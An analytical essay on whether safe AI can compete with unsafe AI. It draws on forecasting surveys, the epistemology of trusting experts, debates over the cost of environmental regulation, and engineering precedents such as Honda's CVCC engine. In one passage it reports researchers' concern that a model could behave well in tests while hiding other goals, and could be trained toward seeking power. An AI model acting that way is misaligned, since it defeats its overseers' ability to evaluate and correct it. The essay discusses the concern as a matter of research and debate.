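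Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. In the spring of 2026, both groups again rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters had raised their average by 0.39 points in nine months and experts by 0.20, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both groups were also asked when AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success. The median superforecaster chose 2028 and the median expert 2030. Both groups expected AI to reach tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

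Base rates from slower periods clearly led some people to underestimate AI. Trends from AI's recent past were more useful, and people who distrusted them because the results sounded too strange usually made worse forecasts. But extending a trend requires repeated measurements of the same thing. Capability tests provide these, and a base rate for the alignment tax would need similar measurements.

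### From capabilities to safety

Someone who was right about AI's abilities isn't necessarily right about its safety. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. If accurate forecasters had leaned towards one of these views, that would have been some evidence for it, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The test was weak, because many of the short-run questions had nothing to do with AI. So far, short-term accuracy gives little reason to favor either side of the dispute about danger, though that might change after more questions resolve in 2030.

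The panel's newer forecasts will take even longer to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a later wave on the benefits of AI, in which experts associated rapid progress with a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

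Such numbers don't show the size of the alignment tax. One expert might expect a catastrophe because making AI safe takes too many resources, and another because careless companies will skip precautions that take almost none. Even the panel's figures on the speed of progress need careful reading. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress didn't ask for the probability of each, although the results were first presented as if it had.

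The 2025 survey included questions a little closer to safety. Its participants, who were almost exactly right about hard mathematics, gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological danger to "high" within the year, and OpenAI did so. Many had doubted that AI could give real help to people without expert training. Participants also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

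*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the next five years. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, AI agents and the growing cost of training. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological networks. Whether safe AI can compete depends on both technical and social developments. How much a safety method reduces performance is a technical question, but customers, companies and governments will decide how large a reduction they accept.

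Among the tournament's resolved questions, those on clean technology come closest to the dispute about safe AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity has to compete with cheaper hydrogen made from natural gas, much as a safe AI would have to compete with an unsafe one. In 2022 the median specialist expected a kilogram of clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. On both questions the specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters and made the larger error, though two questions are too few to establish a rule.

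## When should an outsider trust optimistic specialists?

The specialists in clean hydrogen presumably knew the technology better than the superforecasters did, yet they were further off about its price. Outsiders still need specialists, because someone who has never trained a language model can't work out what a safety method costs. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson who can't judge a subject directly could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about it. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and their past record.

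### Goldman's tests

Laypeople can't check most of an expert's argument, but they can notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks answering every objection is some evidence of greater expertise, though a practised debater may seem better informed without being so. In the 2017 exchange, Krueger never answered Christiano's question about whether safety adds 10% or 1000% to the work. That counts slightly against Krueger, but Christiano had no estimate either. Credentials don't help much here because both sides have them.

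Outsiders can often discover an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites research which found that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs paid for by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those paid for by drug companies. A safety researcher at an AI company has a similar interest in finding that AI can be both safe and competitive, while an organization that raises money by warning about AI has an interest in finding that it can't. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because asking a second expert doesn't reveal it.

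Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be an outsider's best evidence of which specialists to trust. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but on the day, anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Some predictions about AI are harder to check, even afterwards. Krueger expected the most powerful systems to be opaque maximizers with few constraints. Today's leading systems are largely opaque, but researchers still disagree about whether they maximize anything.

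Counting experts can mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand of them adds no evidence for his opinion. Goldman shows that the same can be true of people who sometimes disagree with the guru. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if it is more likely when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A hundred safety researchers who rely on the same few experiments may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

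Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can use such tests successfully. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues against trying to settle experts' disagreements in this way, and Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public isn't equipped to do so. If they are right, an outsider who hears respectable specialists on both sides should remain uncertain about the size of the alignment tax. That conclusion is still useful, because the structural argument depends on the tax being large and the specialists' case depends on it being small.

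### Information and judgement

Some experts deserve trust because they have more information, and others because they are better at weighing the information everyone has. Ned Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, calls the first kind database experts and the second kind analyst experts. Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. If she is drunk, she may have all the data and still draw the wrong conclusion. If she is sober but doesn't know that you have seeded the clouds, you should believe what she would believe if you told her.

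A safety researcher at a leading AI company has seen unpublished experiments, so an outsider has good reason to trust her about their results. Predicting whether the same method will work on a far more capable system depends mainly on judgement, and having seen the experiments helps less with that. The outsider may also know something the researcher doesn't, perhaps about how customers in other industries reacted to expensive precautions. In that case, following Elga, the outsider should ask what the researcher would conclude if she knew it too.

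Elga also considers people who regard each other as equally good judges. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race, and you think horse A won while she thinks horse B did. Elga says you should consider yourselves equally likely to be right. If you gave yourself a 70% chance every time you disagreed, after many races you would conclude that you were the better judge without ever checking a result.

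This doesn't require people to abandon every controversial opinion. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions concerning souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she never regarded Beth as an equally good judge of abortion. Christiano and Krueger similarly disagree about how closely people could examine a powerful AI, so each could reasonably remain fairly confident after learning the other's view. But an outsider with no opinion on the related questions doesn't have this reason to discount either of them.

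### Would you let the specialist decide?

It can be reasonable to learn from a specialist's opinion without adopting it. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that you defer to an expert if you would rather have any decision made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{the expert's estimate of } X \text{ is at least } t] \ge t.$$

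Here X is any quantity, and the left side is your estimate of X after you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t. If you learn instead that the expert's estimate is at most t, your estimate should also be at most t.

The condition allows for underconfident specialists. If a cautious specialist gives some methods a 70% chance of being cheap and 80% of them turn out to be cheap, you can safely let her decide, even though you would give a higher figure yourself. Letting an overconfident optimist decide can lose money. Suppose a company gains $1 million by adopting a safety method that turns out to be cheap, and loses $4 million if the method turns out to be expensive. Adoption makes sense only if the chance that the method is cheap exceeds 80%. A specialist gives a 90% chance to every method he likes, but only 70% of them turn out to be cheap. If he decides, the company loses an average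 of $0.5 million on each method he likes.

The specialist's optimism is still useful evidence. If only 30% of all methods are cheap, learning that he likes one should raise an outsider's estimate that it is cheap from 30% to 70%. The outsider can weigh that evidence and still make their own decision.

People can also limit their deference to particular questions. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. An outsider could similarly defer to a safety researcher about how much computing power a method uses, but not about whether a company that uses it will lose its customers.

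### The dispute over epistemic modesty

In his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who works on biosecurity, distinguishes what seems true to you from what you should believe, all things considered. To decide what to believe, he recommends estimating what an idealized consensus of the relevant experts would be and adopting it. In his view, your own reasoning counts as just one more opinion, so it should hardly affect the result if many better-informed people have studied the question.

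Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He thinks the trustworthiness of experts depends on whether anyone would gain by correcting their mistakes. An amateur can rarely find an underpriced share, because professionals would already have bought it. But Yudkowsky had believed the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was far too tight, and its central bankers stood to lose no money of their own by being wrong. Japan later loosened its policy, and he thinks the results proved him right. One success that he selected himself doesn't show how often confident amateurs are correct, but he is right to ask about incentives.

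Yudkowsky's test supports trusting specialists more about how a safety method affects today's AI products than about whether it will work on future systems. If a company wrongly says that a method doesn't slow down its product, customers will notice, and competitors will have a reason to tell them. But nobody can yet make money by disproving a researcher's claim that the method will keep working on systems beyond human ability.

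Lewis's advice is also harder to follow when the experts disagree. A modest outsider can't adopt both sides' views, so they have to find an intermediate view by deciding how much weight each group deserves. That decision requires some of the independent judgement that modesty was supposed to replace.

Another problem with modesty is that thoughtful people disagree about it. If you respect Yudkowsky's and Lewis's judgement equally, the advice to move towards people you respect seems to require you to become less modest. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, thinks this refutes the fully general advice. He defends a limited version, in which you give ground on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement.

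### When expert intuition is reliable

Experts are sometimes much less reliable than their confidence suggests. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that they have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that under uncertainty their judgements are not significantly more likely to be true. But chess masters do see good moves at a glance. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why some experts' intuitions are reliable and others' are not.

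Kahneman and Klein began with opposite impressions of expert intuition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had confidently assessed candidates for officer training, and later learned that such assessments hardly predicted how the candidates performed. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, usually without comparing alternatives. The two agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough that the available signs reliably indicate what will happen, and enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those signs. Experienced nurses on wards for premature babies can sometimes recognize an infection before blood tests detect it. People who forecast political events many years ahead have neither the regularity nor the feedback. Kahneman and Klein warned that people feel confident in both situations, so confidence is a poor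 guide to whether an intuition is right.

They also noted that a professional can be an expert at some parts of a job and not at others, without knowing which parts are which. A safety researcher may train dozens of models in a year and see within days whether each still writes good code, so she could become very good at judging which training methods damage a model's abilities. She gets no comparable practice at aligning systems more capable than people, but the two problems may feel to her like part of the same subject.

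The pessimists have no better practice, so by this standard their intuition that safe AI would lose to its competitors is no more trustworthy than the optimists' intuition that it would keep up.

### Who becomes a specialist?

People choose their field partly because of what they already believe. Suppose an outsider gives a 30% chance that some method can make advanced AI both safe and competitive. Call this the solvable case. If specialists would be optimistic 90% of the time in the solvable case and 10% of the time otherwise, then meeting an optimistic specialist raises the chance to

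$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 79\%.$$

Now suppose that people who doubt the problem has a solution work on something else. Most of the specialists who remain would be optimists even if no solution existed. If the share of optimists in that case rises from 10% to 60%, the same optimistic specialist raises the outsider's estimate that a solution exists only from 30% to 39%.

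Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Many people enter AI safety because they are worried, and a field full of worried people might contain few optimists even if the problem is solvable. The table adds invented figures for such a field and shows what the outsider should believe after hearing from one specialist.

| Who joins the field | Optimists if solvable | Optimists if not | Chance after hearing an optimist | Chance after hearing a pessimist |
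|---|---|---|---|---|
| People of all views | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Mostly the hopeful | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Mostly the worried | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |

A specialist's opinion is most informative when it goes against the view their field selects for. In the hopeful field, one pessimist lowers the estimate from 30% to 10%, while one optimist hardly raises it. In the worried field, an optimist changes the estimate more than a pessimist does.

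Hearing from more specialists doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows what percentage would be optimists in each case, and specialists who read the same papers don't form their opinions separately. With the figures for the hopeful field, about 90 of a hundred specialists with separately formed opinions would be optimists in the solvable case and about 60 otherwise, so an outsider who knew those figures could easily tell the cases apart. In practice, a poll in which 75% are optimists could support either conclusion.

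Both kinds of selection probably affect AI safety, but they concern different beliefs. Fear of what AI might do draws people into the field, where they choose methods that look promising to them. So outsiders should probably discount a researcher's enthusiasm for her own method more than her optimism about the field. Her praise for a competing method deserves more attention than either.

Surveys provide some evidence that AI safety work selects for people who are already worried. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people who worked on long-term risks from AI. The median of the 44 replies was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, the median chance of human extinction or a similarly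 severe outcome from AI was 5%. The questions differed, and safety researchers might be more worried because they know more, so selection need not explain the whole gap.

### Which specialists are relevant?

The structural argument depends on premises from several fields. Safety researchers know most about what a method does to a model and what it costs to run. Machine-learning researchers who build the most capable systems know more about where the capability comes from, and so whether a safety rule would remove something important. Economists who study competition know more about how quickly customers leave a supplier whose product is 10% more expensive. Few people are experts in all three fields, and a safety researcher who predicts that safe AI will keep its market share is speaking partly outside their expertise.

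AI experts don't necessarily know the arguments about AI safety. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as money and computing power. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. An outsider might therefore give less weight to the lack of worry among these experts, although people who find a field unconvincing also have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

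In Grace and colleagues' survey, 57% of the researchers who answered the question thought the alignment problem was harder than other problems in AI. This offers some support to pessimists, but a problem that takes years to solve can still have a solution with a small alignment tax. Newer surveys, including the panel forecasts of catastrophe described in the previous section, also leave out the size of this tax. Specialists' estimates of it would help an outsider most, but nobody seems to have collected them.

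### What safety researchers think now

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's own alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current language models fairly well aligned, but argued that the hardest problems had not yet arrived. People can still check most of what today's models do, but this will be much harder with more capable models. A model might also behave well in tests while having other goals, and training on long tasks in the real world might reward models for gaining power. Hubinger's employer benefits if customers think its models are safe, so his warning is more credible by Goldman's test of interests.

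Some commenters thought that even his praise for current models was too generous. At about the same time, the safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso was much more hopeful. His *Alignment will happen by default* argued that developers were already producing models that mean well, and that each generation could help align the next. He and Hubinger largely agreed about how existing models behave, but disagreed about whether that behaviour will last as models become more capable. More information about today's models can't settle this, so they disagree mostly as analyst experts in Hall's sense.

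Jan Leike has been among the most prominent optimists. In 2022 he explained that it would be enough to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as people, and then use it to help align its more capable successors, so he did not need a method that would work for every future AI. He expected people to be able to supervise that research because judging an idea is usually easier than having it. In January 2026, by then at Anthropic, he wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable, citing a decline in misbehaviour in tests of newer models.

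If AI did alignment research, the research would get cheaper as computing does, but someone would still have to recognize which of the AI's ideas are good. Nobody yet knows which proposals for aligning systems more capable than people would succeed, so specialists can't check their judgement against results. If they agree on which proposals look best, that might reflect shared knowledge or a shared bias.

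Researchers at the leading AI companies know things that outsiders don't, and many have a financial interest in releasing their companies' models. People who think advanced AI can't be made safe are also probably less likely to take these jobs. A warning from one of these researchers is therefore usually stronger evidence than the same warning from a long-standing critic.

But even a well-informed warning that a particular model is unsafe does not establish how large the alignment tax is. Engineers might need only a short delay to fix the model, or they might have to remove much of what makes it powerful.

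## Have economists had this argument before?

Economists had a very similar dispute in the 1990s about environmental regulation. Nearly all had assumed that a rule against pollution must reduce a company's profits. Michael Porter, who studies competition at Harvard Business School, challenged this in a short *Scientific American* essay in 1991, arguing that strict rules often make companies more competitive. In 1995 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a longer version of his case alongside a rebuttal. Since then researchers have tested both sides' claims on thousands of companies.

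### Two sets of premises

The traditional view rests on three premises:

- A company already uses the most profitable production method available to it.
- A rule against pollution forbids some methods and doesn't create any new ones.
- Some companies were using a forbidden method and have no equally profitable replacement.

The first two premises imply that the rule can't raise any company's profit, for the same reason that the best safe design can't outperform the best design overall. Adding the third premise implies that some companies must lose money. Economists often illustrate the first premise by saying that nobody finds a $10 bill on the ground, because someone would already have picked it up. Likewise, if cleaning up saved money, companies would do it without a rule.

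Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, rejected the first two premises. They regarded most pollution as waste, since a company has paid for material or energy that ends up in a river instead of a product. Managers have limited time and information, so they haven't found every way to reduce this waste. A rule gives them a reason to look, and they may find methods that nobody had used before. A lax rule might lead a company only to fit a filter, but a strict one can force it to redesign the whole process, which is more likely to save money. The savings could cover part of the cost of complying with the rule. If they exceeded that cost, the company would gain an advantage over foreign rivals that had no such rule.

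Porter and van der Linde expected this only from some rules. They wanted regulators to set predictable targets, leave the method to the companies and encourage continuous improvement.

### What the success stories proved

Most of their evidence came from individual companies. Raytheon, an electronics manufacturer, had to stop cleaning circuit boards with CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought eliminating CFCs completely would be impossible, but they found a reusable cleaning agent that lowered costs and improved the average quality of the boards. Dow Chemical had to close some ponds it used to evaporate waste water, and it spent $250,000 on a new process that saved $2.4 million a year.

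Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such savings were special cases and tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. They wrote that with hundreds of thousands of American firms under environmental regulation, "it would be hard not to find instances" of a firm that gained. Even if rules helped only one firm in a thousand, Porter could have collected hundreds of success stories. The economist Richard Morgenstern compared this kind of research to looking only at the winners of a race.

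Palmer and colleagues also contacted some of the companies in Porter's examples. Officials at Dow and three other firms said that environmental protection was a significant net cost to their company, despite some savings, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* In 1992 the whole country spent $102 billion on pollution control, while the estimated savings were less than $2 billion. Official figures may miss the benefits of a redesigned process, but the true savings would have to be more than 50 times the estimate to cover the entire cost.

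Porter and van der Linde also cited a broader study of 181 waste-reduction measures at 29 chemical plants. Only one measure raised costs overall. But managers at these plants mentioned the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than regulation. Managers usually choose measures that they expect to pay, so the study provides little evidence about measures they would take only if the law required it. In a footnote, Porter and van der Linde conceded that no list of cases could prove that companies can always innovate, but added that nobody had collected cases pointing the other way.

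Both the success stories and the national totals could be accurate if the returns to innovation are very uneven. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 million to meet a rule. Nine of them save $200,000 each, and the tenth makes a discovery that saves $5 million. Together they spend $10 million and save $6.8 million, a net loss of $3.2 million, but a case study of the tenth company would show a $4 million gain.

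### How a rule could raise profits

The main theoretical objection to Porter's hypothesis, as Ambec and Barla describe it, is that it requires companies to systematically ignore profitable opportunities. Economists have since proposed several reasons why companies might do this. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reviews them.

Some of these reasons concern managers, whose interests can differ from their company's. New equipment takes money and effort now but saves money later, so a manager who gives too much weight to the present may keep postponing it until a legal deadline ends the delay. Managers may also exaggerate the cost of a new technology to their superiors and keep part of the budget for their own purposes, and a rule can make this less rewarding.

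There is some evidence that managers overlook savings. A Canadian programme sent consultants to small and medium-sized firms to look for ways to prevent pollution, and all of its first 187 projects made money. But the programme required each firm to carry out a profitable project. Its success shows that many firms had savings to find, but does not show that they would have gained from a rule that ignored profitability.

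Research spillovers, in which one company's research also benefits its rivals, provide a different explanation. Suppose each of two companies could spend $100 million developing cleaner technology. The work would earn $80 million for the company that did it and, through imitation, $80 million for the other. Neither will start, because a company acting alone would lose $20 million. If a rule makes both do the research, each spends $100 million and receives $160 million.

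A company outside the rule would do even better, receiving $80 million without spending anything while its regulated rival lost $20 million. So a requirement can benefit an industry when it binds every company, even though any one company would gain by escaping it. Spillovers are a reason for common rules, but they don't help a careful company compete with a careless one.

A head start could provide such help. Scandinavian paper makers adopted cleaner processes early, and the firms that supplied their bleaching equipment then won customers abroad. Porter and van der Linde acknowledged that a head start helps only if other countries move in the same direction. American firms became experts in cleaning up abandoned toxic waste sites, but that expertise has little value abroad if no other country requires similar work.

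The idea of hidden profits is also attractive, whether or not such profits are common. Tuck School of Business' *The Downside of Hopeful Theories* points out that managers can use it to argue that regulation is unnecessary, and campaigners can use it to build friendlier relationships with companies.

### Innovation without a profit

Economists distinguish a weak version of Porter's hypothesis, that well-designed rules prompt innovation, from a strong version, that this innovation often more than covers the cost of complying with the rules. The research that Ambec and colleagues review mostly supports the weak version. In one study, a 1% increase in companies' spending on pollution control was associated with a 0.15% increase in their research spending. That study found no clear link between pollution control spending and the total number of patents, but several others found that stricter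 rules led to more patents on environmental technology.

More environmental research doesn't necessarily make a company better off, because it may replace research or investment that would have earned more. In American paper mills, for example, strict air and water rules tended to divert investment from productivity to pollution control.

The strong version has less empirical support. Most of the older studies found that regulation reduced productivity, and one estimated that rules on sulphur dioxide slowed productivity growth at American electric utilities by 43% in the 1970s. Some later results were more favourable. Oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive than other American refineries despite stricter rules on air pollution. But Ambec and colleagues conclude that the evidence as a whole still points to a negative effect on business performance.

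One of the most informative studies used a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialized countries. Companies that faced stricter rules innovated more, and this innovation improved their business performance, as Porter had predicted. But the rules also harmed performance directly, and the gains from innovation offset only part of that harm.

The timing of the measurements may have hidden some of the gains. Many studies compared the strictness of rules with productivity in the same year, which left no time for new methods to take effect. When researchers followed 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec for several years, they found that stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year, had a slightly positive effect in the second and brought larger gains in the third and fourth. The gains outweighed the initial loss. In 2013 Ambec and colleagues knew of no other study that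 had followed the effect for so long, so the result was promising but limited support for the strong version.

The design of a rule also matters. In 1992 Sweden began charging plants for nitrogen oxide emissions and let them choose how to reduce them. A study of 114 plants found that they made large reductions at little or no cost, mainly through learning and better technology. Many of the studies that found harmful effects didn't distinguish flexible rules like this from rules that prescribe a particular device. They are therefore weaker evidence about Porter's claim, which concerns good regulation, than about regulation as governments usually practise it.

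The traditional economists were probably right that most environmental rules cost companies something, but most of the regulated industries did not move to countries with lax rules. A small extra cost therefore does not seem to decide international competition by itself. Some evidence suggests that strict rules do drive production abroad, but the effect is not strong enough to be the main influence on trade or investment, which also depend on wages, transport and access to customers.

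### Predicted and actual costs

People can be right that a rule will cost money and still misjudge how much. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson used forecasts from regulatory agencies, not from companies that might want to exaggerate. In an earlier draft (1999), they explained that they counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within its stated margin of error, so they would not have counted a forecast that was 20% too high as an error.

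The result looks weaker when we divide the total cost by the amount of pollution removed. Forecasts of this unit cost were often accurate for rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal agency for workplace safety, and they were too high about as often as too low. The forecasts were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

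Total cost and unit cost can diverge because a rule may achieve less than planned. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. If only 60 factories comply, the total is $12 million and the forecast looks 67% too high. But the agency was right about the cost per factory, and 40 factories are still polluting. This happened with a 1976 rule on coke ovens, where industry spent far less than expected mainly because many plants did not fully comply. Similarly, employers met a rule on lead at work largely by giving workers protective gear instead of installing the equipment the agency had planned for. The gear protected the workers, but the air in the plants still contained a lot of lead years later.

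In other cases the pollution was never as bad as the agency thought, or would have fallen anyway. America's programme to reduce sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, set a limit on total emissions and let power plants trade permits. Forecasters did not foresee about two million tons of reductions that came from railway deregulation and other causes unrelated to the programme. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) adds that when some of the improvement would have happened without a rule, the forecast of the rule's benefits is also too high.

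### Why engineers did better than expected

New technology explains many of the genuine overestimates. Regulators often have to show that companies can comply using existing equipment, so they leave out methods that engineers haven't developed yet. Within a year after the United States limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, a company began selling a process that regulators had not foreseen. It greatly reduced exposure and improved production.

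Sulphur dioxide control improved through a series of smaller changes. Forecasters assumed that scrubbers, which clean a power plant's exhaust gases, would remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide, but scrubbers typically removed about 95%. Plant operators also learned to burn mixtures with up to 40% low-sulphur coal in older boilers, where forecasters had expected only 5%. According to Porter and van der Linde, analysts had predicted a first-phase permit price of $300 to $600 or more per ton, and the actual price was about $170 to $250.

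Some adjustments needed no advanced technology. When the American government considered a strict limit on a toxic chemical in beef, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices and destroyed three.

But technology doesn't always arrive when regulators want it. The workplace agency had expected new smelting methods to help companies comply with its lead rule. The only American smelter that used one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another method was still not ready. Delay can also make an early cost forecast look less accurate than it was. Chemical companies worked hard on CFC substitutes during the two years the government spent preparing its rule, so complying immediately might have cost nearly as much as forecasters first predicted.

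Administrative habits push estimates upwards too. Agencies sometimes calculate the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one, and they may soften a rule at the last minute without recalculating its cost. Companies have a strong incentive to complain when an estimate is too low but little reason to object when it is too high.

### Doubts about the record

Harrington and colleagues could include only rules whose actual cost somebody had assessed. Eight of the 25 rules in their draft used economic incentives, although such rules make up a tiny fraction of regulation. Economists like incentives and can easily observe permit prices, which may explain why they had studied so many of these rules. Since agencies overestimated the costs of seven of the eight, the sample probably makes forecasts look more pessimistic than they usually are. Supporters of regulation can choose cases as selectively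 as Porter did. Smart Prosperity Institute (2018) used five cases to argue that people overestimate the cost of environmental rules, while acknowledging that Canada had very little public analysis of actual costs.

Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) were more cautious in a later review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*. They examined 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules and called the earlier evidence of overestimation "largely suggestive", because the reviews behind it covered small and overlapping samples, used some unpublished studies and often measured actual costs only roughly. Few of the newer studies could estimate the total cost of a rule, and 11 of the 28 were about the sulphur dioxide programme.

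Companies complied with 10 of the 13 rules differently than the EPA had expected. This often saved money, as when car makers developed cleaner paints with their suppliers instead of installing equipment to capture the fumes. But the EPA was sometimes too optimistic. It predicted that replacing petrol with ethanol would save a lot of money because petrol would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022, but the two prices stayed close.

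Even the sulphur dioxide programme, the favourite example of an exaggerated cost forecast, is less clear than it seems. Fraas and colleagues report that the few estimates of its total cost were not vastly different from the EPA's forecast. A permit price measures the cost of removing one more ton, so it can fall a long way without an equal fall in the total cost.

Forecasts and later assessments also tend to leave out the same indirect costs, such as management time and disrupted production. Researchers have tried to estimate these by comparing what companies say they spend on pollution control with the change in their total costs. The draft by Harrington and colleagues cites one estimate, for 11 industries, that each dollar of reported spending raised total costs by about 80 cents, because of savings elsewhere. In a study of the steel industry, the figure was as high as $12.

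### A real cost and an exaggerated forecast

Pulp and paper companies predicted that a set of environmental rules would cost $16.40 per ton. One study found that the actual cost was $4.00 to $5.50, about a quarter to a third of the prediction. An economist would have been right to say only that the rules would cost something, but a forecast of mill closures based on the companies' figure could have been badly wrong.

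Palmer and colleagues therefore had the stronger case that most regulation doesn't pay for itself, while Porter was right that people who ignore innovation will often overestimate the cost of regulation. But that doesn't justify halving every cost forecast, because many forecasts were accurate and some of the apparent savings came from companies ignoring the rules. An AI safety measure could likewise seem cheap because it provides little of the planned safety.

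Harrington and colleagues noticed that if technological progress makes regulation cheaper than expected, it should do the same for public works, yet railways and defence projects are notorious for exceeding their budgets. Part of the explanation may be who benefits from the forecast. A contractor and the government department that wants a new railway both gain from a low estimate, while companies that oppose a rule gain from a high one. An AI developer promoting its own safety method gains from a low estimate, but may gain from a high one when a government proposes to make that method compulsory.

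## Where did safety come cheaply in engineering, and where did it not?

Engineers often have to meet a second goal, such as clean exhaust or secure software, without giving up much of what the customer pays for. Sometimes they seem to get a free lunch, an improvement on one goal that costs nothing on the others. This can happen in four ways:

- The old design had slack, meaning waste that engineers could remove.
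- Research made better designs possible.
- The second goal served the first. For example, a factory that makes fewer faulty products also spends less on repairs.
- Somebody else paid.

If a safety rule leads a company to remove waste, a rival can remove the same waste without adopting the rule and get ahead again. If research improves all designs equally, the safe design gets better but stays just as far behind. It catches up for good only if research helps it more than the unsafe design, or if safety also serves the design's main goal, so that rivals have their own reasons to copy it. A company that shifts the cost of safety to somebody else stays competitive without reducing that cost.

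The seven cases below are well known and had different outcomes, and there is some record of what people expected and what happened. Famous cases tend to be extreme, so the share of successes among these seven can't be used as a base rate. They are more useful for understanding why adding a second goal, such as safety, required little sacrifice in some cases and a lot in others.

### The car engine that Detroit dismissed

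The American Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter* reports that car makers claimed this was technically impossible. Honda, a motorcycle company that had begun making cars only in 1963, met the 1975 limits with a new engine, the CVCC, which used less fuel than conventional engines of similar output.

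*Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980) explains how the engine worked. Each cylinder had a small extra chamber around the spark plug. About 5% of the charge entered this chamber as a rich mixture, four parts air to one part fuel, which lights easily. The other 95% entered the main cylinder as a lean mixture, twenty parts air to one part fuel, which a spark alone might not light. The burning rich mixture lit the lean one. The overall mixture, about 17 to 1, contained more air than the fuel needed, so less fuel was left unburned. The main charge also burned slowly, which kept the peak temperature low enough to limit nitrogen oxides and gave the fuel time to burn completely.

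Detroit's engineers replied that the CVCC had serious drawbacks in power and fuel economy, that converting American factories would be expensive, and that the design probably wouldn't work in a big V-8 engine. Tests by Honda, the EPA and others disproved these objections. From 1974 to 1977, CVCC cars had the highest estimated mileage of the 300 cars the EPA tested. By 1977 Honda was making more than three times as many passenger cars as in 1972 and exporting over half of its output.

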